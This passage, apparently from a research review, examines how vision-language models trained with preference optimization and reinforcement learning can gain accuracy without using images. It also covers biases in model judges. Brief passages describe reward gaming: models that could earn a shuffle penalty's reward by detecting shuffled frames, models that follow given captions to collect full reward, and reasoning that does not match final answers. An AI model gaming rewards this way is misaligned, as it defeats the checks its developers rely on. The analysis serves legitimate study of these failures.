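On average, MISP-DPO did best for all three models in the study, while mDPO and CHiP surprisingly did worse than plain DPO for all three. On LLaVA-1.5, MISP-DPO improved results over the starting model by an average of 30.1%, plain DPO by 21.1%, CHiP by 5.6% and mDPO by 0.2%.

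These averages may mislead because they weight percentage changes on nine measures equally, so an accuracy that rose from 12.3% to 22.6% under plain DPO counts as an 84% gain. The comparison also used mDPO's original β of 0.1 but set β to 0.5 for MISP-DPO. MISP-DPO did worse at 0.1, so that setting may explain some of mDPO's poor results. Still, the comparison suggests that adding an image term does not reliably beat plain DPO on new data. Training with plain DPO on the RLHF-V pairs used here reduced LLaVA's hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 51% to 38%, whereas training on the pairs used in 2024 had increased it.

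### Judges that prefer the fuller answer

Human labels are expensive, so developers often have another model judge the answers, as VLFeedback did. The judge's biases can then appear as patterns in the preferred answers.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar et al., 2026) compares judges' accuracy with and without the image. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models and two benchmarks, the image never raised accuracy by more than about four percentage points, and in two cases it slightly lowered it. These differences can understate how much a judge uses the image, because verdicts that the image corrects are offset by verdicts that it makes wrong.

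The judges mostly favoured the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, context or detail. When people also preferred that answer, GPT-4o agreed with them 85.3% of the time. When people preferred the less informative answer, usually because the other contained an error, GPT-4o agreed only 26.3% of the time. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the benchmark's pairs, which raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, its accuracy would have been about 56%.

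GPT-4o also labeled which answers were more informative, which may exaggerate its own gap, but other judges showed the same preference, with gaps of 41 to 60 points on that benchmark. Length explained only part of the preference, as with Li and colleagues' reward models. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, GPT-4o's gap shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points.

A judge may also read an image correctly and still choose an answer that contradicts it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, took correct answers and changed a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the reasoning plausible. They asked judges to choose between the original and altered answers, and separately asked them about the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, chose wrongly in 30.5% of cases. In slightly more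 than half of those, it had answered the question about the picture correctly, so better perception alone would not have prevented the mistake.

Park and colleagues then trained a judge to rank the correct answer first, the one with only a visual error second, and the one with both visual and reasoning errors last. This reduced the judge's error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%. But a language model wrote the altered answers, so they could contain telltale wording like POVID's. Training a text-only judge on the same data would show how much of the improvement depends on the image.

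Some newer judges do react strongly when the image disappears. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) asked 26 models to score answers from 1 to 10, first with the original image and then with a black or unrelated one. It measured each drop in score as a fraction of the largest possible drop, so lowering a 9 to a 5 counts as 0.5, half of the possible drop to 1.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
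|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.1 kept most of its original score even when the picture was unrelated to the answer. The LLaVA-Critic models, which were trained specifically for judging, did worse than average, and the larger one did worse than the smaller. To test whether judges gave black images high scores only because they had to give some score, Lee and colleagues let three judges decline to answer. The judges declined in 7 to 26% of cases, and with this option their remaining scores changed even less when inputs were missing.

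Tests with edited images can suggest better grounding, but they are harder to interpret. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, inserted one false visual claim into an explanation and then edited the image to make the claim true. A judge that uses the image should change its verdict. Their score is the rate at which verdicts changed after the edit minus the rate at which they changed after the image was merely re-encoded, so a judge that ignores images scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. VisualPRM-8B, a reward model that scores the steps of an explanation, averaged 0.57. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, the only recent model among the nine judges, had the highest average, 0.70.

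A low score can also mean that the judge did not notice the edit. On a set of 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision preferred the true explanation to the false one every time with the original image, yet it scored 0 on the edited ones. The model could use images, but averaged over all four datasets, it spotted the false claim no more often than chance. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that a judge's verdicts cannot follow edits more often than its reading of the image changes. The same limit applies when developers use such edits as a training reward, so a model cannot learn to look at the image from edits it does not see.

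### From the reward to the answers

A text bias in the reward matters most if it affects the answers that users get. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by having InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and a reward model select the highest-scoring one. GPT-4o then graded the selected answers on three benchmarks. One of these, MMHal-V, is a version of MMHalBench that also shows the grader the images.

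| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

In three of nine cases, selecting answers with a standard reward model gave worse results than no selection. The clearest case is RLHF-V on MM-Vet, where picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers lowered the benchmark score by 3.5 points. The reweighted reward models did better than the standard ones in all nine comparisons and never did worse than no selection. Reliance on wording therefore seems to have led the standard models to choose worse answers, though the grades come from GPT-4o, which itself tends to favor informative answers.

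Training a model against a reward model could do more damage than using the reward model to select answers. Selecting from 64 answers can only surface what the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rewarded phrase common even if it was rare at the start. LLaVA's hallucinations rose from 57% to 65% after DPO training, but there was no image-free copy of LLaVA to show whether neglect of the images caused the rise. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model against a standard reward model and another against a reweighted one, then compare how each copy's answers change when the image changes.

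## Reinforcement learning on correct answers: gains made without learning to see

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to compare answers with a key, which avoids model judges' bias toward longer or more detailed answers. But the program cannot detect whether an answer came from the picture. Ye and colleagues' comparison of real diagrams with gray canvases was part of a larger experiment on how much this matters.

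### Four versions of one training run

They started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and ran 100 steps of GRPO on 1,288 problems from Geometry3K, a public set of geometry questions with diagrams. Each step used 512 problems, so training covered each problem about 40 times. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the image encoder stayed fixed.

The four training versions paired each question with the real diagram, a caption, a plain gray canvas, or nothing. The untrained 3B model had written the captions without seeing the questions. Ye and colleagues trained each version three times and tested all of them on 601 new problems. The table shows the untrained model's average accuracy and each trained version's gain over it in percentage points.

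| Trained with | Tested with real diagrams | Share of the real-diagram gain | Tested with gray canvases | Tested with no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model (accuracy) | 17.5% | | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Real diagram | +23.8 | 100% | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Caption | +17.1 | 72% | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| No image | +13.7 | 57% | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Gray canvas | +12.5 | 52% | +1.4 | +3.2 |

The repeated runs agreed well. Gains ranged from 22.3 to 24.8 points with real diagrams and from 10.6 to 13.6 with gray canvases.

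Training on gray canvases recovered even more of the gain with a 7-billion-parameter model. The untrained model solved 141 of the 601 problems, the one trained on real diagrams solved 290, and the one trained on gray canvases solved 257. Gray-canvas training therefore recovered 116 of the 149 extra correct answers, or 78%, with a 95% interval of 64 to 92%. The interval reflects only the choice of test problems. Each 7B version had a single run, so it is too early to say that larger models generally recover more.

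The other 48% at 3B may not all come from learning to see, because real diagrams also make the reward more informative. The untrained model gets 17.5% of problems right with a diagram and 9.0% with a gray canvas. If every training problem had those odds, 62% of five-answer groups would contain both right and wrong answers with diagrams, against 38% with canvases. A model that learned only geometry would therefore learn it faster with diagrams. The caption runs, which recovered 72% of the gain without any pictures in training, also suggest that some of the 48% didn't depend on learning to see.

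### Why the gains need a diagram at test

Models trained on gray canvases probably need real diagrams at test time because solving a diagram problem takes at least two steps, and training without the diagrams can improve the second.

Suppose a model gets the facts it needs from a diagram 60% of the time and, once it has them, finishes the solution correctly 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 18%. If training on gray canvases raises the rate of correct solutions from 30% to 50%, accuracy with diagrams rises to 30%. Without a diagram the model rarely has the facts, so accuracy stays close to zero. These numbers are invented, but the resulting accuracies are close to the measured ones. The model can get better at finishing solutions without seeing diagrams because the wording of some problems gives enough information to solve them or guess well. Rewarding those correct answers reinforces the theorems,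 the algebra and the way of stating a result, which also help when there is a diagram.

Ye and colleagues did not measure the two steps separately. *SeePhys Pro* gives some evidence that a model can succeed at one and fail at the other. It uses 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions, from text only to a single image containing everything. Average accuracy across 15 models fell from 49.2% on the first version to 35.8% on the last. The largest drop, 7.4 points, came when the labels and quantities moved from the text into the diagram. Of the problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved as text, it solved only 64.8% in image form, so a lack of physics knowledge does not explain the other failures. Blind training on physics problems raised accuracy but did not reliably close these gaps, as one would expect if it mostly improved the solving.

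Some gains from training without images appear even when the test also has none. Ye and colleagues also trained the 3B model on ViRL39K, a larger and more varied collection of visual questions. Accuracy rose by 20.4 points with real images in both training and test, and still rose by 14.9 points with gray canvases in both. Much of what the model learned must therefore have come from the wording of the questions and the usual answers.

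### Reading a marked value and finding a named point

A benchmark score mixes many skills, so Ye and colleagues also tested the Geometry3K models on simple plots. In one task, a mark shows where to look, and the model reads the value there. In the other, the question names a point, and the model must find it before reading its coordinate. Each question comes with two plots that have different answers, and a pair counts as solved only if the model gets both right. The untrained 3B model solved 32.0% of pairs in the first task and 45.5% in the second.

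| Trained with | Reading a marked value | Finding and reading a named point |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | +14.3 | +1.8 |
| Caption | +10.7 | +0.6 |
| No image | +10.8 | −1.3 |
| Gray canvas | +13.8 | −2.8 |

Training on gray canvases, which contain nothing to read, improved plot reading nearly as much as training on geometry diagrams did (+14.3), so the gain doesn't show that the diagrams taught the model to read plots. The encoder was fixed, so the language model must have become better at using or reporting information it already received. Real diagrams improved the model's ability to find a named point by only 1.8 points, which was statistically equivalent to zero within a 5-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

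The three gray-canvas runs made very similar errors on named points. Each lost 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved and gained 22 to 24 others. Thirty-nine of the lost pairs were the same in all three runs. Within those pairs, all three runs got the same 40 plots wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. In 14 cases, that answer was 1 instead of −1. On 29 of those 39 plots, at least one run trained on real diagrams made the same mistake, so the gray canvases cannot be the whole cause. The missing minus signs are also a reason for some caution about the task, because a model that finds the right point but drops the sign scores the same as one that never finds it.

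### Four hundred steps with real diagrams

A model's grounding can weaken even when the images are kept in training. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on Geometry3K for 400 steps in two independent runs, using real diagrams throughout. Benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, while accuracy on the named-point pairs fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

The losses are about 29 and 25 pairs out of 600. Both are statistically distinguishable from zero, the second barely, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 7.8 points. A steady benchmark score can also hide changes in which problems the model gets right. In the first run, the model's correct answers on the 601 test problems rose by only three between steps 100 and 400, but 137 problems switched between right and wrong.

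The cause of the loss is unclear. Compared with the 100-step experiment, these runs were longer, used unfiltered problems, added a reward for format, and updated the image encoder. Damage to the encoder is an obvious candidate, since updates that help with geometry diagrams could spoil the vectors the model needs to read plots. But the gray-canvas runs lost 2.8 points on the same task with a fixed encoder (the interval runs from 0.2 to 5.5), so some loss is possible without changing the encoder. Repeating the 400 steps with the encoder fixed and everything else the same would test whether changes to the encoder contributed. The evidence so far is two runs of one small model under one recipe.

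The 7B model was an exception in its 100-step run. Training on real diagrams raised its score on the named-point pairs from 76.8% by 3.5 points, and its score on a newly generated copy of the task by 3.8 points. Training on gray canvases raised these scores by 1.2 and 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. So the larger model probably learned a little about finding things in a picture from real diagrams, even though it could get most of its benchmark gain without them. How much gray-canvas training helps also depends on the task. It recovered almost none of the gain on plots built so that nobody could answer without looking.

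### Medical images

Gains made without using the image matter more when the image is a medical scan. MedVLThinker, a project that trains vision-language models on medical questions, found that reinforcement learning on text-only questions helped its models slightly more than training on questions with images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) therefore tested whether the project's released models used the images.

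One study compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained on about 23,000 text-only medical questions, and one trained on PMC-VQA, a dataset of medical images with questions. The test used 100 questions from each of four datasets: PathVQA (microscope slides), PMC-VQA, and two radiology sets, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Every model answered each question with the right image, with a gray canvas, and with a random image from the same dataset.

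The visual reliance score is accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the random one. Image sensitivity is the share of answers that change when the random image replaces the right one, whether or not either is correct. The researchers also searched each explanation for visual claims, such as a statement that the scan "shows" something, and counted a claim as ungrounded if the answer stayed the same after the swap.

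| Model | Accuracy | Visual reliance score | Image sensitivity | Responses with ungrounded visual claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 48.2% | 38% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 50.0% | 40% |
| Trained on images | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 39.8% | 43% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that training on images raised accuracy while weakening grounding. The evidence for the accuracy gain is weak. The gain of 2.3 points is about nine questions out of 400, and accuracy rose on PMC-VQA and VQA-RAD but fell on PathVQA and SLAKE. The 8.4-point drop in image sensitivity is better supported because it appears in all four datasets. They report no confidence interval for the drop, but treating the two models' answers as independent gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

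The drop is harder to interpret. If the question is whether the liver looks normal and both scans show a normal liver, a perfect model gives the same answer twice, and its correct description of the first scan counts as an ungrounded claim. Some of the original model's sensitivity may also have been noise. On VQA-RAD, training on images lowered sensitivity from 43% to 29% but raised the visual reliance score from 9 to 17 points. If every changed answer had moved between right and wrong, the right image would have helped the original model on 26% of questions and hurt it on 17%, compared with 23% and 6% for the trained model. It seems more likely that the trained model is less easily misled by images than that it ignores them.

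Zafar and colleagues suggest instead that better text shortcuts could have raised the visual reliance score. This seems wrong, because a rule that uses only the text gives the same answer with either image, so it adds nothing to the difference between the two results.

The PMC-VQA results are much stronger evidence of shortcuts. Training on images raised accuracy by 7 points with the right image (from 50% to 57%), but by 19 points with a gray canvas (from 29% to 48%) and 19 points with a random image (from 25% to 44%). The model was also trained on this dataset, so it could have learned which answers PMC-VQA questions tend to have. These figures are rough because they come from 100 questions, but a 19-point gain is hard to dismiss.

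The text-trained model cannot serve as the matched run without images, because its questions came from a different source.

In one example, a text-trained model used visual language with little support from the image. It was asked whether the liver was normal but was given a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. It noted that a chest X-ray shows little of the liver, then described the liver as normal anyway. The model trained on images declined to judge.

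### Abilities the model already had

Another explanation for such gains is that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already had. If Qwen2.5-VL could already do the geometry, but only unreliably, almost any training that made it more reliable would help, with or without diagrams.

The most striking evidence comes from text-only mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, with several different rewards, most of which did not favour correct answers. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, by 29.1 points from 49.4%. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Rewarding the model for putting its answer in the required box raised it by 13.8.

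Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so something else in the algorithm must be changing the model's behavior. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. The limit is a percentage of that probability. If it is 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while the cap for a token at 90% would be 108%, so clipping never stops it from rising. Decreases are still limited for both tokens. Over many random updates, the model therefore becomes more likely to do what it was already likely to do.

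For this model, one such habit was writing Python code to work through a problem, without running it. Under the useless rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. At those accuracies, the switch to code cannot account for the whole gain. Using code 90% of the time would give an accuracy of 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points, and using it every time would give a gain of 11.5 points. Something else must have improved too, or the problems that the model newly solved with code were easier than average.

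Memorised answers are another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination, meaning that test problems had leaked into the model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that useless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fit this explanation. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training data ended, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

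Recall of this sort probably explains little of the Geometry3K result. If training had helped the model recall answers from the wording of a question, the gains would have appeared even without the diagram, but without it they never exceeded 4.4 points. The model could still have memorised answers together with their diagrams, which this test would not detect.

To check whether training had only taught the model to state its answer in a form the checker could read, Ye and colleagues excluded the 104 of 601 test problems for which the checker could extract no answer before training. The untrained model was right on 21.1% of the remaining 497. Training with real diagrams raised accuracy on these by 20.0 points, training without images by 10.7 and training with gray canvases by 10.1. The gray-canvas runs recovered 51% of the gain from real diagrams, almost the same share as on the full test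 set.

Some of the improvement came from producing usable answers. Of the roughly 143 extra problems that the real-diagram runs solved, about 44 were among the 104 that had no usable answer at first. For the gray-canvas runs, it was about 25 of 75. Even these gains are not purely due to format, because the model still had to get the problem right. An answer that the checker can read may also be wrong because of how it is presented, so the other 497 problems are not entirely free of format effects. The check still shows that blind training did more than make answers readable.

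It does not rule out that the model already had the ability. Ye and colleagues leave that question open and cite Yue and colleagues, who found that untrained models can match or beat trained ones if both get enough attempts at each problem. The two explanations are compatible. If training mostly makes existing skills more reliable, that would explain why gray canvases recover so much of the gain.

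One useful experiment would be to give the untrained 3B model many attempts at each Geometry3K problem, with the diagram, and see whether it sometimes solves the ones that the trained versions newly get right. Another would be to train on Geometry3K with random rewards. If accuracy still rose by about ten points, even the rewards for correct blind answers would have contributed little.

The choice of model may matter more than either. Training with useless rewards raised the scores of Qwen models, but it mostly failed to help Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's open model, OLMo, and sometimes lowered their scores. Shao and colleagues therefore advise testing such results on several model families. Ye and colleagues trained only versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and all three models in the medical comparison are also versions of it.

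## How grounding is lost over training and over long answers

A model can come to use the image less over many training steps. This can also happen within a single answer, if the model relies more and more on its own written reasoning as that reasoning gets longer. Comparing the model before and after training does not show when the change began.

### A jump early in training

To find out when the change happens, Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to answer questions about videos. Xu used GRPO and kept the image encoder fixed. At intervals during training, Xu tested the model on 640 five-option questions about the order or progress of events, none of them in the training data. The model answered each question twice, once with the video frames in order and once with them shuffled. The shuffle score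 is the share of questions on which the two answers matched.

When the reward covered only correctness and format, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 for about 16 steps, then rose to 0.91 by around step 24 and levelled off. In a shorter, 80-step run with a different random seed, the score rose over the same interval and reached 0.90. With 640 questions, the standard error is below 0.02, so the choice of questions does not explain the rise. The rise came much sooner than the small loss on named-point plots that Ye and colleagues measured after 400 steps.

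It is less certain that the model stopped using the videos. It already scored 0.75 before the jump, while picking at random after the shuffle would score 0.2, which Xu treats as the chance level. If the model always kept its answer on a share u of the questions and picked at random on the rest, its score would be u + 0.2(1 − u), and u would have been 69% before the jump and 89% after it.

Many of these questions may not depend on frame order. If a question asks what a girl does after dropping her cup, and only one of the five options happens anywhere in the video, a careful viewer gives the same answer whether or not the frames are shuffled. Even when order matters, a random shuffle leaves any two frames in their original order half the time. The model may also have become better at recognising actions in single frames, which would make its answers more stable. Xu reports accuracy only after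 the score had levelled off, so the results cannot rule this out. A better test would use pairs of videos that show the same events in opposite orders and have different correct answers.

### Rewarding a changed answer

Xu then trained the model with a penalty for answers that survived the shuffle:

r = r_base − λh, where r_base = 0.9a + 0.1f

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct, f is 1 if it is in the required format, and h is 1 if it is correct and stays the same after the shuffle. Each is 0 otherwise. The table gives the reward for an answer in the required format.

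| Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, changes after the shuffle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, stays the same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With λ at 1 or 2, a wrong answer earns more than a correct answer that stays correct when the frames are shuffled. This is a bad incentive on any question that doesn't depend on frame order. The model could also earn the full reward by detecting that the frames are shuffled and switching to another option, which requires no understanding of the events.

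The next table shows where the runs levelled off, as shares of all questions. The last two columns follow from the others by subtraction.

| λ | Shuffle score | Accuracy | Correct, stayed the same | Correct, changed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the share of answers that were correct and unchanged by the shuffle fell by 40 points. The share that were correct and changed with the shuffle rose by only 13 points, while the share that were wrong rose by 27. Xu notes that accuracy fell less than the shuffle score and infers that the penalty removed answers the model had got right without using the video. But a reward that gives credit for wrong answers could also have damaged real skills. The shuffle score cannot distinguish between these explanations,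 because the penalty trained the model on the same kind of shuffle. Testing the model on a different change, such as removing the frames that show the answer, would show whether it had come to depend more on the video in general.

Xu also tested when to apply the penalty by taking copies of the model at different points in the run without it and training each for 50 more steps with λ = 1. The copy taken before the jump ended with a shuffle score of 0.60. The copy taken during the jump fell only to between 0.74 and 0.78, and the copy taken afterwards stayed between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that the penalty works best before the shortcut has formed.

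The timing of the penalty may matter. In GRPO, a penalty provides no training signal if every answer in a group receives it, and that becomes more common once the model nearly always gives the same correct answer. But the copy penalised early also started from a lower score, and 50 steps may have been too few for the copy penalised late. In another run, the score rose to 0.89 despite a penalty from the first step, then fell only partway back, to 0.67, with further training. Each penalised run used a single seed, so it is hard to tell an effect of timing from ordinary variation between runs.

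### Longer reasoning and misread images

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and each new word depends on the image, the question and the text so far. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) use "visual forgetting" to mean a decline in the image's influence as this text grows. They studied three reasoning models that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-VL.

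Researchers interrupted the models' reasoning at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose over the early part of the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks whose questions depend heavily on the images, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak, which cancelled almost all the benefit of reasoning.

Tian and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1. About 55% came from misreading the image and 33% from faulty logic. In 32% of cases, apparently a share of all errors, the model misread the image but had given the correct answer when interrupted earlier.

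That figure probably overstates how often longer reasoning led the model to a wrong answer, and Tian and colleagues call the measure loose. A model that picked among four options at random would be right at least once in five interruptions about 76% of the time. Real answers at neighbouring points are much more alike than random picks, so chance has a smaller effect than this. However, the measure also ignores questions that the model first got wrong and then corrected. The two-point fall in accuracy is a better estimate of the net harm because it counts both corrections and new errors.

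Tian and colleagues point to attention as a possible cause. Attention is the set of weights a model uses to combine information from earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In an example from a mathematics benchmark, the share of attention on the image fell almost to zero as the reasoning went on. Some decline is unavoidable because the weights add up to one. If a model weighted all tokens equally, 1,000 image tokens and 100 question tokens would give the image 91% of the weight at the start and 48% after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A model may also need the image less once it has written down what the image contains.

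When Tian and colleagues reinserted the image at four places in the reasoning, average accuracy rose by about 1.5 points. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" also helped, though less. That sentence contains no visual information, so the model still had access to what it needed but was underusing it, which makes "forgetting" a slightly misleading name. Inserting an unrelated image at the same places would show how much of the gain comes from the interruption rather than the image's content.

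### Checking perception during training

Repeating the image makes every answer more expensive, so Tian and colleagues also changed the training, in a method they call vision-anchored policy optimization (VAPO). For each training image, GPT-5 wrote true and false statements about visual details without seeing the question. During training, the method cut the model's reasoning at 20 random points and asked at each one whether a statement was true. Let sₖ be 1 if the model judged statement k correctly and 0 otherwise, and let aₖ be the position of the cut in a reasoning text of length T. The perception score is the weighted average

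R_perc = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = exp(1.5 aₖ / T)

A judgment at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. Only correct answers receive an extra reward of 0.1 × R_perc, so the model can't increase its reward with reasoning that keeps its perception intact but is too short to solve the problem.

The perception score has a weight of only 0.1, but when all five answers in a group are correct and in the right format, it alone determines which ones GRPO reinforces, even if the scores differ only slightly.

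The resulting 7B model averaged 51.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 49.1% and 59.9% for Vision-R1. The two models had different training data, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the perception checks. More convincing evidence is that accuracy rose as the number of checks per answer increased from zero (ordinary GRPO) to 20, where the gain levelled off. The new model also beat Vision-R1 with repeated images on a set of four benchmarks, by 53.8% to 51.7%, though most of that lead came from HallusionBench.

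The checks test whether the model can still judge a statement about the image when asked, not whether it uses the image in its reasoning. GPT-5's false statements may also be recognizable from their wording, as the altered answers in the POVID preference data were. Early in training, the model's score on the checks fell sharply, then recovered. Tian and colleagues suggest that the rewards for correctness and format dominated at first. This resembles Xu's early jump, although the two experiments measured different things.

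### When longer reasoning helps

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. Across five perception benchmarks, all eight hallucinated more than the originals. Models trained only with reinforcement learning did better than those that had supervised fine-tuning first. The table shows results for the 7B models on a new benchmark of 500 perception and 500 reasoning questions.

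| Model | Supervised fine-tuning first | Perception accuracy | Average length on perception questions | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1 | No | 62.3% | 90 | 51.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL | No | 63.3% | 110 | 50.4% |
| MM-Eureka | No | 62.0% | 140 | 54.0% |
| MM-R1 | No | 60.3% | 140 | 54.0% |
| R1-OneVision | Yes | 55.7% | 163 | 44.2% |
| OpenVLThinker | Yes | 59.2% | 188 | 48.9% |

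R1-OneVision and OpenVLThinker produced the longest reasoning on perception questions and had the lowest perception accuracy. They are also the only two models with supervised fine-tuning, and they did worst on the reasoning questions. They may be weaker models overall, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of length itself.

To vary reasoning length within one model, Liu and colleagues averaged its internal vectors separately over long and short reasoning texts, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages as the model wrote. Accuracy rose with length and then fell, peaking at shorter lengths on perception tasks than on reasoning tasks. Steering could itself harm the model's performance, but two other ways of controlling length gave a similar pattern. Leaving the reasoning empty lowered accuracy on both kinds of task, so some reasoning helps with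 perception too. This suggests that not every extra sentence weakens the model's use of the image.

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) suppressed the reasoning of five models on five sets of spatial questions. Accuracy was higher than with normal reasoning in 12 of the 25 cases, lower in 12 and the same in one. ViGoRL-Spatial, a model trained to tie its reasoning to places in the image, improved on all five sets, while most of the others had mixed results. If reasoning regularly harmed perception, suppressing it should have improved accuracy on spatial questions more often.

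The benchmark results that Tian and colleagues collected are just as mixed. VLAA-Thinker, one of their three reasoning models, scored 5.2 points below Qwen2.5-VL on MMStar but 4.7 points above it on HallusionBench. Vision-R1 scored 6.5 points above Qwen2.5-VL on MMStar and 0.5 points below it on HallusionBench. Many of these scores come from different papers, whose test settings may differ. The evidence suggests that overlong reasoning modestly hurts performance in some models and on some image-heavy tasks, but it doesn't establish that more reasoning generally makes models use the image less.

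### Misleading captions and false starts

A model can also give too much weight to text it didn't write. Zhao and colleagues put a false caption before each question, such as "This is an image with five chairs" for a picture with a different number. In a separate test, they began the model's reasoning with the same kind of false claim and let the model continue. Both changes substantially lowered the accuracy of the five reasoning models, which other teams had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning.

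The content of the added text caused the fall in accuracy. A neutral caption ("This is an image.") had little effect, and a correct one raised accuracy. A warning that the caption might be wrong recovered some of the accuracy lost to false captions, but also removed some of the gain from correct ones. The models evidently did not check the caption against the picture very well.

A false opening pushed the probability of the correct option close to zero for Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker. Adding "but I think" after it restored much of that probability, so the models still had the information. Offering "I'm not sure" as a choice usually lowered accuracy slightly, and no model chose it more than about 12% of the time on average, so having to pick an option does not alone explain the failures.

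OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy. They still made odd compromises between text and image, such as treating a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a false caption. The comparison somewhat favours these models because Zhao and colleagues could not write the opening of their reasoning directly and had to request it in the prompt, and because they excluded responses that contained no answer.

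A language model also judged whether the conclusion of each reasoning text matched the final answer. The open models that best resisted false openings had the most mismatches. This can happen because a model that repeats the false claim in its reasoning but answers from the image produces a mismatch even though its answer is correct. If the model instead follows the claim through to its answer, it is wrong but there is no mismatch. A mismatch makes the explanation untrustworthy, but the model may still have used the image well.

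Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on spatial and counting questions, with geometry problems added in some runs. Accuracy rose during training, even on prompts with misleading text, but the model's reasoning matched its answers less and less often. Adding a mix of correct and false captions and reasoning openings to 40% of the spatial and counting prompts during training brought accuracy under false captions close to normal. It helped less with false openings and did not stop the decline in consistency.

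Rewarding only answers that were both correct and consistent restored the match between reasoning and answer. But when Zhao and colleagues combined this reward with the added texts, the model learned to follow the correct captions and openings, which easily earned the full reward, instead of learning to tell them from the false ones. Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between choices of training data.

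### Abilities outside the training task

Training on reasoning questions can also weaken abilities that those questions do not test. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 70,000 reasoning questions. They trained other versions with added data from general visual tasks, such as locating objects and reading text. This is called replay because it repeats kinds of tasks the model has already learned.

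| Benchmark | Original model | Reasoning only | Replay, equal weights | Replay, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (marking a described region) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text in images) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.7 |
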